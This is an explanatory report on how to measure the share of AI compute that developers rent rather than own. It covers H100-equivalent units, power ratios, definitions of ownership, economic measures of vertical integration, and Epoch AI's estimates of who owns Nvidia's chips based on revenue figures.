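# Measuring how much AI compute is contracted out and how much is self-operated

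## What it means to rent or to run AI compute

Companies that develop large AI models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips each. The computing capacity these chips provide is called compute. Developers mainly either rent it from an outside company that owns the chips or use chips that they or their parent company own and run. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly rent. Google and Meta own very large fleets of chips, and their AI labs use part of them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, that belong to its parent SpaceX.

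No public register records who uses which chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip ownership and use from public evidence, finds that the arrangement behind a data centre is often secret, even where satellite pictures and permits show the building in detail. Estimates of the split between rented and self-run compute therefore have to rely on indirect evidence such as chip sales, power capacity, company accounts and contracts. They also depend on how "own" and "compute" are defined.

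### Chips, and how to count them

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times, much of which can be done in parallel. Greg Jackson and Connor Hogg describe the main kinds of chip used for this in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025). The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally made for video games. Nvidia is the leading seller. Application-specific chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium, are less flexible than GPUs but more efficient at one kind of work.

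Fleets mix kinds and generations, so a bare count of chips means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which rates every chip against one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for the H100 (1,979 trillion) and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

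Google's TPUv7 works out to about 2.3 H100e, a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system to 2.53, and Amazon's Trainium2 to 0.66. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that most workloads cannot use, and those figures are double the ones that belong in the formula. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so Epoch AI has to check in each announcement whether a company is counting superchips or GPUs.

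AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines the unit a little differently, using Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 trillion operations per second times 8 bits), so the two definitions agree for chips rated at 8 bits. Both measure theoretical peak speed and leave out memory, the network between chips, and whether the chips are in use.

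### IT power and building power

Developers and builders more often quote capacity in megawatts or gigawatts, and these figures depend on where on the site the power is measured. Epoch AI works outwards from the chip, using Nvidia's GB200 as the reference. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it, because it also holds ordinary processors, memory and networking. All the computing equipment together, including the switches between servers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and this total is the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring the whole building to about 1.4 times the IT power. Together, these ratios mean the building needs 2.44 watts for each watt at the GPU. One GB200 GPU rated at about 1,200 watts accounts for about 2,090 watts of IT power and 2,900 watts of building power.

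Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total power to its IT power. It is normally averaged over a period, and Google reported 1.09 across its data centres for 2025. The ratio at full load matters more for sizing a site, and it is a bit higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud owners and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Announcements do not always specify whether a site's stated capacity is IT power or total power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a "one-gigawatt data centre" has room for a gigawatt of computing equipment if the figure is IT power, but only about 710 megawatts if it is total power. Sites also typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

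### The layers of a data centre, and who holds them

AI compute is built in layers. The bottom layer is land and power, which currently take the longest to get ready. In *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*, an analyst's note that draws partly on unnamed industry sources, Bajarin (2026) puts a grid study at six to twelve months and a new substation at another two to three years. The next layer is the building, with its cooling and backup generators, followed by the chips, which sit in servers wired into a network. Somebody has to operate all this daily, replacing failed parts and keeping the network up. The top layer is software, which consists of a control plane that manages access and assigns jobs to chips and, above it, the developer's own code for training and serving models.

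The layers differ widely in cost. Epoch AI uses a round figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. Whoever buys the servers and networks therefore pays about two-thirds of the total.

Five arrangements cover most of what happens in practice. The table gives the typical case; individual contracts differ.

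| Arrangement | Land and power | Building | Chips | Daily operation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud rental | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company, shared among customers | Cloud company | Cloud company's control plane, developer's code on top |
| Dedicated cluster run by a cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord, often to the developer's needs | Cloud company, reserved for one developer | Cloud company | Split; the developer often schedules its own jobs |
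| Leased chips in a partner's building | Partner | Partner | A leasing company, or the partner | Developer or partner, by contract | Developer |
| Owned chips in a leased building | Landlord | Landlord | Developer | Developer, with the landlord looking after the building | Developer |
| Full ownership | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Ordinary rental is what most people mean by the cloud, where any customer can rent capacity on demand. Renting a dedicated cluster is legally much the same but very different in practice, because the cluster serves only or mainly one customer. For example, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana was built for Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats Anthropic as its sole or main user. Amazon still owns the chips, which are its own Trainium2 design.

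Bajarin thinks the large cloud companies prefer to own and operate their data centres when they have time to build them. If a landlord can deliver power and a building sooner, they lease the shell and install their own chips, so they keep the control plane and the customer relationship. They buy complete compute from another provider only when serving demand now is worth paying the extra margin. This ranking is Bajarin's judgement and not something the companies report, although Alphabet, Google's parent, has described outside capacity as a bridge until its own data centres are ready.

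Cloud companies are also tenants and customers, so contracts can form chains. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave. Adding up contracts without tracing these chains counts some chips twice.

### Four things that "own" can mean

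In the simplest sense, the owner of AI compute is whoever holds legal title to the chips. But a joint venture or special-purpose company may hold title and lease the chips to the firm that people usually think of as the owner. Epoch AI therefore assigns ownership informally and warns against using its figures for financial analysis. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's.

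Operational control is the power to decide what the machines do, such as moving them from serving customers to research or switching them off. The right to use capacity is narrower. It gives a renter a certain number of chips for a certain number of hours, and the renter may or may not have any further control over the machines. Epoch AI counts compute as "used" when it is available to a developer in this sense, even if some of it sits idle.

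The rental terms also determine who loses money if the chips stand idle. Under short, on-demand rental, the provider carries that risk, along with the risk that the hardware loses value faster than expected, and includes both in its price. A long take-or-pay contract, under which the customer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity, moves much of the loss from idle chips to the customer. Long contracts are common in this market; the research firm SemiAnalysis calls five years typical for AI clouds. A developer with a five-year take-or-pay contract does not own the chips, but during those years it stands to lose money from idle machines much as an owner would. The provider keeps the chips, whatever they are worth at the end, and bears the risk that the customer cannot pay.

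These senses can give different counts when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, on their own chips. The developer may be unable to use those chips for research. Anthropic nonetheless pays for the compute, books all the revenue and passes a share back to the cloud company. Before 2026, OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows the accounts, so it attributes the capacity to Anthropic in the first case but not to OpenAI in the second, though the chips do the same kind of work. This is defensible as bookkeeping, but a count based on whose model is running would include both, and one based on operational control might include neither.

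Ownership of the chips is the most workable way to separate contracted compute from self-operated compute. Compute is contracted when an outside company owns the chips and the developer uses them under an agreement, and self-operated when the developer owns and runs the chips. Chips that a developer owns and runs in a leased building therefore count as self-operated. Leased chips count as contracted even if the developer's own engineers look after them, though this is the least clear-cut classification because a long lease can resemble a purchase on credit.

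### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get an allocation of compute from their parent company, rather than renting most of it from an outside company or owning a fleet. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other internal uses and Google Cloud's outside customers, including Anthropic. Chips that Anthropic has rented are not available to DeepMind. At Meta, the lab competes for capacity mainly with the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

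Compute that a parent company supplies to its AI lab is self-operated if the boundary is drawn around the whole company, but not if it is drawn around the lab, since the parent owns the chips and decides how many the lab may have. Both descriptions are true, so it is fairest to treat parent-supplied compute as a separate category. Unlike a renter, the lab doesn't depend on an outside supplier that might favour a competitor, but it presumably has no contract to hold the parent to when cloud customers offer more for the same chips.

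It is also harder to measure, because an internal allocation produces no public invoice. Epoch AI tries to include frontier models and basic AI research and exclude the core business, but acknowledges that the two can't be separated cleanly. Google's own division between cloud and internal use doesn't help much, because Google Cloud includes most business use of Gemini, which is DeepMind's model.

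Compute can move between categories with little physical change, as happened at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI described xAI as the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used. When SpaceX bought xAI, the same chips became parent-supplied. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older Memphis data centre, to Anthropic, and the chips there became contracted compute.

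### A share of what, in which unit

The share of AI compute that is contracted out depends on the denominator, and there are three reasonable choices. The broadest is all the AI compute in the world, which includes compute used by recommender systems, scientific laboratories and smaller AI companies. A narrower choice is the compute used by frontier developers, the companies and labs that train the most capable general models. The third is newly added capacity, which covers only a recent period. The share measured this way changes fastest when developers change how they buy compute.

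The rented share of compute can vary widely depending on what is counted. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute, and frontier developers use 200 of them, including 150 that they rent. They rent 15 per cent of the world's compute and 75 per cent of what they use. If they add another 200 units the next year and rent 50 of those, the rented share of their new capacity is 25 per cent, but the rented share of everything they use falls only to 50 per cent. A reader who saw 75, 50 and 25 per cent in three different articles might well think the articles disagreed.

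The world total is also ambiguous because chips are sold before they are put to use. Vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after that. The stock of chips has grown so fast that the totals in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) for the same date differ noticeably depending on the lag assumed between sale and use.

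The unit of measurement affects the rented share as much. If a developer rents 100 megawatts of Trainium2 and owns 100 megawatts of GB200s, both measured as IT power, it rents half its compute by power. On the specifications in Epoch AI's models, a Trainium2 needs about 871 watts and a GB200 GPU 2,090, so the developer has roughly 115,000 rented chips and 48,000 of its own, which makes the rented share about 70% by chip count.

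| Unit | Rented | Owned | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 115,000 | 48,000 | 71% |
| IT power | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50% |
| H100e | 75,000 | 121,000 | 38% |

The rows differ only in the unit of measurement. H100e is the best of the three units for measuring how much computing a developer can do. Companies often disclose power, which can be converted to H100e only if one knows roughly which chips are on the site.

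Money is the most awkward unit. A rental bill covers the chips, the building, the electricity, the staff and the provider's profit, whereas an owner pays for the chips upfront and spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Costs also differ between fleets. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less per hour to run than a GB200, for similar speed. Google also pays no margin to an outside cloud company. Equal spending can therefore buy quite different amounts of compute. Financial figures also mix yearly flows with balances at a point in time. Bajarin compares cloud companies' capital spending with their backlog of signed contracts and rightly cautions that the ratio does not measure how much of the demand they can physically serve.

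### Who wants the number

Forecasters care mainly about how much compute developers use, because the compute available for research and training drives much of the progress in AI, regardless of who owns it. Renting affects how quickly that compute can grow, because a developer that rents can expand by taking over capacity that others would have used. Once little of that capacity is left, the developer's growth depends on how fast the industry can produce chips, as Epoch AI argues.

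Competition authorities look at the relationship between the cloud company and the AI developer that rents from it. The largest cloud companies sell compute to AI developers and also build models that compete with theirs. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the European Commission and national authorities as particularly focused on these ties. At an OECD roundtable in December 2025, officials and experts discussed how combining chips, cloud and models in one firm can make it more efficient but can also let it shut rivals out. Assessing these relationships requires knowing which supplier each developer depends on and how easily it could leave, which a total amount of compute does not show.

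Policymakers who want to regulate AI through cloud providers need to know who operates the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, treats operators as jurisdictional "hooks" because a government can reach a data centre abroad through the nationality of the company that runs it, though claiming jurisdiction does not by itself bring control. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act builds on a similar distinction, and Tech Policy Press describes its four tiers as requiring different degrees of European ownership and localisation. A map of data centres cannot settle these questions because many of the machines are open to remote users through the cloud, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions. A duty on cloud companies to check their customers covers only rented compute, since a developer that runs its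 own chips has no cloud provider to check it.

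## What the economics of vertical integration can measure

A developer that runs its own chips does for itself what another developer pays a cloud company to do. In economics, vertical integration is the extent to which a firm makes an input itself instead of buying it. Economists have several ways to measure it, most of them designed for factories. A simple count of what a firm makes and what it buys works well for compute. But the classic ratio of value added to sales is very unreliable for AI developers, because they often have large losses and the price of their main input keeps changing.

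### Value added over sales

The ratio comes from Adelman (1955), in *Concept and Statistical Measurement of Vertical Integration*. It divides the income that arises inside a firm by the firm's sales:

integration = Y ÷ S, where Y = wages + profit before tax + interest + depreciation

A firm's revenue either goes to other firms for goods and services or remains as one of these kinds of income. Y therefore also equals sales minus purchases, which economists call value added. If every firm did everything itself, firms would sell only to consumers, and the ratio for the whole business sector would be 1. Each sale from one firm to another adds to total sales without adding to total income, so the ratio falls.

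This example compares two developers with the same sales, one that rents all its chips and one that owns them. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| | Renter | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 30 | 32 |
| Rent for compute | 50 | 0 |
| Electricity and repairs for the chips | 0 | 8 |
| Other purchases | 10 | 10 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 25 |
| Interest | 0 | 5 |
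| Profit before tax | 10 | 20 |
| Income (Y) | 40 | 82 |
| Y ÷ S | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The ratio ranks the two developers correctly, as Adelman expected when he remarked that a firm that bought instead of renting would be more highly integrated. But the owner bought its chips from a company such as Nvidia, and because that payment is capital spending, it isn't counted in the year's purchases. The depreciation on the chips is then counted as income that the owner generated. Adelman's tables also give the ratio without depreciation, and by that measure the owner would score 0.57. More than half the gap between the two developers therefore depends on whether depreciation is included.

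Losses distort the ratio more. Suppose the renter is growing fast and spends $60 million on wages, $150 million on compute and $20 million on other purchases, still with sales of $100 million. It loses $130 million, so its income is −$70 million and its ratio is −0.70, which is meaningless as a degree of integration. An owner with similar operations and purchases of $44 million would score 0.56. If the renter's sales then rise to $400 million on the same purchases, its ratio rises to 0.58, slightly above the owner's, though it still doesn't own any chips. Adelman called the volatility of profits an important defect of the figures and thought the possible error was largest for capital-intensive firms.

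A change in the price of compute has a similar effect. If rental prices fall by 40 per cent, the renter in the table pays $30 million instead of $50 million for the same chips. If its own prices hold, the $20 million saved becomes profit and the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A 40 per cent increase in rental prices would lower the ratio to 0.20. The owner stays at 0.82 in both cases because its costs were fixed when it bought the chips. A fall in rental prices would therefore make an industry of renters look as if it were bringing compute in-house.

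One remedy is to correct for prices. Montresor and Vittucci Marzetti's *Outsourcing and structural change* discusses a measure that divides the services an industry buys by its output, both at constant prices, and treats an increase as a sign of outsourcing. This works only if technology does not much change how much of the service each unit of output needs. That is a poor assumption for AI, where better chips and algorithms keep changing how much computing a given result takes. The paper also discusses dividing bought-in services by wages. For the renter in the table, that ratio would be 1.67 before the fall in prices and 1 after it, so price changes distort this measure too. In any case, correcting a developer's rental bill for prices means working out how much compute the bill paid for, and anyone who knows that can count the compute directly.

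Adelman's ratio also depends on where a firm stands in the supply chain. Adelman illustrates this with a primary producer, a manufacturer and a distributor that each add a third of the final value. For AI compute, the three could be a chip maker, a cloud company and a developer, assuming for simplicity that chips last only a year. The chip maker's ratio is then 1.0, the cloud company's 0.5 and the developer's 0.33. If the cloud company takes over the chip maker, its ratio rises to 1.0. If it takes over the developer instead, its ratio rises only to 0.67, although the added stage is the same size. If the chip maker takes over the cloud company, its ratio stays at 1.0 despite the integration.

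The ratio is close to useless for a lab inside a larger company. Alphabet's ratio would mostly reflect its advertising business, and anything Google charged DeepMind for compute would cancel out in the group's accounts. Adelman's alternative measure, inventories divided by sales, avoids the bias towards the start of the chain, but it relies on goods being stored between stages of production, and computing time can't be stored.

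### The share made in-house

A more direct approach is to pick one input and work out how much of it the firm supplies to itself:

in-house share = own input used ÷ all of that input used

For compute, this is self-operated H100e divided by all the H100e the developer uses. It ranges from 0 for a developer that rents everything to 1 for one that owns everything. A developer with 30,000 H100e of its own and 70,000 rented scores 0.3, and that score doesn't change if the developer loses a billion dollars or rental prices halve.

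The result applies to only one input. Adelman observes that every firm is integrated in the widest sense, because one could imagine splitting it into an earlier stage that sells to a later one. The developer that owns all its chips has an in-house share of 1 for computing, but 0 for chips and perhaps 0 for electricity. Google designs its TPUs, so it is integrated one stage further back than Meta is when Meta runs Nvidia's GPUs, yet both score 1 for the computing they do on their own machines. The result also depends on what counts as the firm. A lab that gets 90 per cent of its compute from its parent and rents the rest scores 0.9 if the firm is the whole group and 0 if it is the lab alone.

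### Flows inside the firm

When a firm owns both a supplier and a user of the same input, one can also measure the flow between them. There are two natural ways to do it, and they can give very different answers:

output share = internal flow ÷ everything the supplying unit produces

input share = internal flow ÷ everything the using unit needs

Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) studied such flows for American firms in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*. In a copper example from their slides on the work, one plant makes $100 million of ingots, and another plant of the same firm gets all the ingots it needs to make pipes, worth $10 million, from the first. The output share is 10 per cent and the input share is 100 per cent. Four invented cases illustrate the same two shares for compute, counting only flows from a company's fleet to its own AI lab.

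| | Fleet (H100e) | Lab's use (H100e) | Output share | Input share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that rents everything | 0 | 200,000 | undefined | 0% |
| Developer that owns everything and uses it all | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Owner that rents two-thirds of its fleet to a rival | 300,000 | 100,000 | 33% | 100% |
| Large company whose lab uses a fifth of the fleet | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 100% |

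The input share is the in-house share calculated for the whole group as one firm. It can't distinguish the last three cases. The output share can, but calculating it requires knowing what compute the lab uses as well as what the company owns.

Atalay and colleagues found that American companies that owned a supplier did not keep most of its output. If the same is true of AI compute, figures on who owns the chips may not show who uses them. The researchers linked the US Economic Census, which identifies the firm that owns each establishment, to the Commodity Flow Survey of 1993 and 1997, in which a sample of establishments reported shipments from one week in each quarter. They treated two industries as vertically linked if at least 1 per cent of one industry's sales went to the other. They counted a shipment as internal if an upstream plant sent it to a postcode where the plant's firm had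 a downstream plant. The sample contained 6.3 million shipments from about 67,500 upstream establishments.

Of these establishments, 49.7 per cent sent nothing to downstream plants of their own firm. The median establishment sent them less than 0.1 per cent of its shipments by value. The share was 7 per cent at the 75th percentile and 38 per cent at the 90th. Only 1.2 per cent of establishments shipped everything within the firm.

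The matching rule could count too many internal shipments, because another firm at the same postcode may have received the goods, or too few, because the researchers could observe only about nine in ten postcodes. When Atalay and colleagues counted every shipment to a county where the firm had a downstream plant, the median rose to 7.2 per cent, and a quarter of plants still had no such shipments. In twelve industries from an earlier survey of case studies on integration, among them coal mining, oil refining and cement, the median was 4.9 per cent. To check that the supplying plants weren't just too big for their sister plants, they also calculated the share of downstream plants' purchased materials that came from within the firm, using firms with suitable data. The median was 0.3 per cent. Some values exceeded 100 per cent, which is impossible for a true share, so the two sets of data evidently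 match only roughly.

Firms must have some other reason to own these chains. Atalay and colleagues propose that ownership mainly helps firms move intangible inputs, such as good management and knowledge of customers, between units. If they are right, Google could gain from owning both its TPU business and DeepMind even while it sells much of the compute to others, because its chip designers would learn what the people who train models need.

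Newer evidence suggests that trade in goods within firms is more common than earlier studies found. In *Trade within Multinational Boundaries*, Alfaro, Conconi and colleagues (2025) linked customs records to data on the foreign affiliates of American multinationals. They found that 57 per cent of affiliates traded with their American parent in 2019, as did 73 per cent of those in North America. Earlier work with survey data had estimated that the median affiliate shipped nothing to the rest of its company. Alfaro and colleagues attribute much of the difference to errors in the survey, which omits some transactions and does not cover small affiliates' trade with their parents. They also cite Garg and colleagues (2023), who found that Indian establishments with a supplier inside their firm bought about 40 per cent of products only from within the firm.

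The customs results do not overturn the finding about American plants. Alfaro and colleagues recorded whether an affiliate traded with its parent, while Atalay and colleagues measured the fraction of a plant's shipments that stayed in the firm, and did not use the survey that contained the errors. An affiliate that ships 2 per cent of its output to its parent counts as trading in the first study but as barely integrated in the second. Ownership does keep some shipments inside the firm. According to *How Wide is the Firm Border?*, one more plant of the same firm in a destination postcode increases shipments there as much as a 40 per cent cut in distance would.

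Owning a compute supplier does not show where its output goes. If a company owns a quarter of the world's AI chips, its lab can use at most that quarter from the company's own fleet, and may use far less. Working out how Google divides its fleet therefore requires other evidence. Compute also has no equivalent of the shipment surveys. The Commodity Flow Survey covers goods, customs records leave out services, and users receive computing over a network rather than as a shipment.

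### Why firms make or buy

Theories of why firms integrate can at least suggest where to expect contracted compute. Adelman describes the basic choice as whether to make or buy. Managers can give instructions within their own firm but have to bargain with other firms.

Oliver Williamson's theory, from the 1970s, concerns the cost of that bargaining. Firms have to find a supplier, write a contract, check that both sides keep to it and renegotiate when circumstances change. A firm should make an input itself when these transaction costs exceed what it saves by using an outside specialist. Transaction costs tend to be high when one side must invest in something that has little use elsewhere, and when future conditions are hard to specify in a contract.

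For AI chips, these two conditions favour different choices. An Nvidia GPU can run almost anyone's model, so a cloud company that loses one customer can rent the same machine to another, which favours renting. But developers can't predict with much confidence how many chips of which generation they will need in three years. New generations arrive quickly, and each may give both sides a reason to renegotiate the contract. A short contract avoids this problem, but there may be no chips to rent when it ends. Williamson's theory therefore suggests renting for steady, predictable work, and owning where needs change often and shortages make it risky to depend on finding a new contract.

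Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) concentrated on one particular danger, now known as hold-up. Suppose a cloud company builds a cluster for a developer that has promised $3 per chip-hour, and running the cluster costs $0.50. Once the cluster exists, the developer threatens to leave unless the price comes down. How much it can extract depends on the next-best customer:

amount at risk = price from the current customer − price from the next-best customer

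If somebody else would pay $2.90, only $0.10 is at risk and the threat is weak. If the cluster is so unusual that nobody else would pay more than $1, the developer can force the price down almost to $1. The cloud company would accept because $1 still covers its running costs, but it would never recover its construction costs. A supplier that foresees this will refuse to build, insist on a binding contract or merge with the customer.

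A supplier risks little when its chips are scarce and easy to move between customers, so the hold-up theory gives developers little reason to own them. Scarcity does put the developer at risk, because when its contract ends, the supplier may have other customers waiting and the developer may be unable to find another supplier at short notice. A developer that has written its software for Trainium or TPUs has fewer alternatives than one whose software runs on GPUs. Chips age quickly, which limits the risk to both sides because the value at stake shrinks each year.

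By the same reasoning, firms should most want to own the land, the building and the power connection, which last for decades and can't be moved. In Bajarin's account, large cloud companies in a hurry lease the building and own the chips, which is roughly the opposite. This fits the theory if sites with power are so scarce that any landlord could quickly find another tenant. But then the theory predicts very little, because scarcity has removed the risk of hold-up from nearly every layer, at least for suppliers. The long take-or-pay contracts in this market do suggest, though, that suppliers worry about being left with idle machines once the shortage ends.

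Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) defined integration as the ownership of assets. No contract can provide for everything, and the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which they called the residual right of control. This right strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining and so gives the owner more reason to invest in making the asset valuable, but whoever gives up ownership loses some of that incentive. Acemoglu (2010) notes that this property-rights theory, unlike Williamson's approach, predicts that integration has opposite effects on the investments of the supplier and of the producer it supplies.

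Who should own the chips then depends on whose effort matters more and is harder to write into a contract. The cloud company should own them if the difficult part is finding power, building quickly and keeping the machines running, and the developer should if most of the gain comes from fitting the model and the hardware to each other. Scarcity makes residual control more valuable, because the owner decides who gets any spare capacity. SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it owned the chips, whereas a company leasing them would have needed the owner's permission or a lease that allowed it. Rapid ageing makes residual control less valuable, because a long contract may cover most of a chip's useful life and leave the owner little to control afterwards.

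Observed arrangements are weak evidence for any of these theories, because the theories all leave out whether the developer can afford to buy. At Epoch AI's round figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a loss-making company may rent because it can't raise the money, even where owning would suit it better. The contract terms that would help distinguish the explanations are mostly secret.

### Concentration is a separate matter

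Competition authorities often describe a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are in per cent, the index runs from nearly 0, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. A market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, while a market of four equal firms has an HHI of 2,500.

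The HHI measures how concentrated a market is and doesn't measure vertical integration. If the firm with 40 per cent of the chips buys an AI developer that owns none, the HHI for chip ownership stays at 3,000, even though the developer used to contract for its compute and now gets it from its parent.

The result also depends on which quantity the shares measure. Suppose the four firms are chip owners A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all chips. A uses half its chips in its own lab and rents the other half to an independent developer, X. B rents all its chips to X. C and D use all their chips themselves.

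| Shares of | Shares (per cent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | A 40, B 30, C 20, D 10 | 3,000 |
| Chips used | X 50, A 20, C 20, D 10 | 3,400 |
| Chips rented out | B 60, A 40 | 5,200 |

The rental market looks by far the most concentrated because it excludes C and D, which sell nothing. Adelman had a related complaint about the concentration figures of his time, which were available only for sales and so ignored how integrated each firm was. Market shares based on cloud revenue have a similar gap, because they leave out every chip a company keeps for its own use.

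## Estimates of who owns the chips, built from sales figures

Chip sellers earn revenue whether buyers rent the chips out or use them themselves. Sales figures therefore cover the chips that cloud revenue misses, and they are the usual starting point for estimating who owns the world's AI compute. The main public estimate is Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI divides each vendor's chip revenue by an average price to get a number of chips, converts the chips to H100e, and allocates them to owners. Where a vendor or owner discloses better data than revenue, Epoch AI uses that.

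### From revenue to H100e

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into computing and networking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the companion dataset on chip sales starts from the computing part and takes off 1 to 5 per cent for software and cloud services. Nvidia's remarks to investors give a rough split between chip models, and analysts and the press supply prices. For each model:

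chips sold = computing revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. If hardware made up 97 per cent of that, the H100 and the similar H200 made up 80 per cent of the hardware revenue, and their average price was $28,200, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of these two chips. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024 is about 2.7 million. Epoch AI works quarter by quarter and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with prices and shares drawn at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median result as its estimate, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

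Uncertain prices weaken these estimates. Reported H100 prices for 2024 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover only the bare chip and others include a share of the whole server. Epoch AI settled on $25,000 to $32,000. Converting chip counts to H100e then requires only the chips' specifications, but it magnifies errors in the count of newer chips because each one equals more H100e.

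Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the second figure means 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell GPU, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e, 7 or 8 per cent below the 11.6 million from Huang's figures. Epoch AI has not resolved the difference, but suspects that its Blackwell prices are too high or that it has assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

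### Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers

Nvidia does not publish a list of the companies that end up with its chips. Its regulatory filings give the shares of its largest customers without naming them, and many of those customers assemble servers for others. Its remarks on earnings are more useful because they describe broad groups of final customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset collects these remarks up to January 2026, and the last two rows below come from later remarks.

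| Quarter ending | Group | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers | Roughly 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers | About 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers | Just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% |
| July 2026 | Hyperscalers | About 50% |
| October 2026 | Hyperscale customers | 56% |

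*Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reports the CFO's July 2026 remark. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* gives the October figure, $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion.

The rows are hard to compare because they may not all cover the same companies. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. The share rose from about 50 per cent in July 2025 to slightly over 50 per cent in January 2026, but the later figure includes Meta, which buys a great many chips, so the share of the original four fell. The rise to 56 per cent in October 2026 is real only if Nvidia's figure still covers the same five companies.

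Epoch AI divides the total among companies using two outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, most recently in January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024. Omdia's total for Nvidia is well below Epoch AI's, possibly because it covers only part of the year, so Epoch AI uses Omdia's proportions and scales the five companies' combined share to 45 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

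| | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to 45% | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

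The first and third columns agree well, but Epoch AI chose the 45 per cent figure partly to match Bloomberg, so only the proportions between companies are independent evidence.

Bloomberg's shares are of everything Nvidia sells, including gaming chips, while Nvidia's own remarks are about data centres. Of every $100 Nvidia earned in 2024, about $88 came from data centres and about $19 from Microsoft. If Microsoft bought only data-centre products, its share of that business was:

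19 ÷ 88 = 21.6%

Epoch AI records this as 21 per cent. Converting the other three companies' figures the same way gives a total of 48 per cent for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google.

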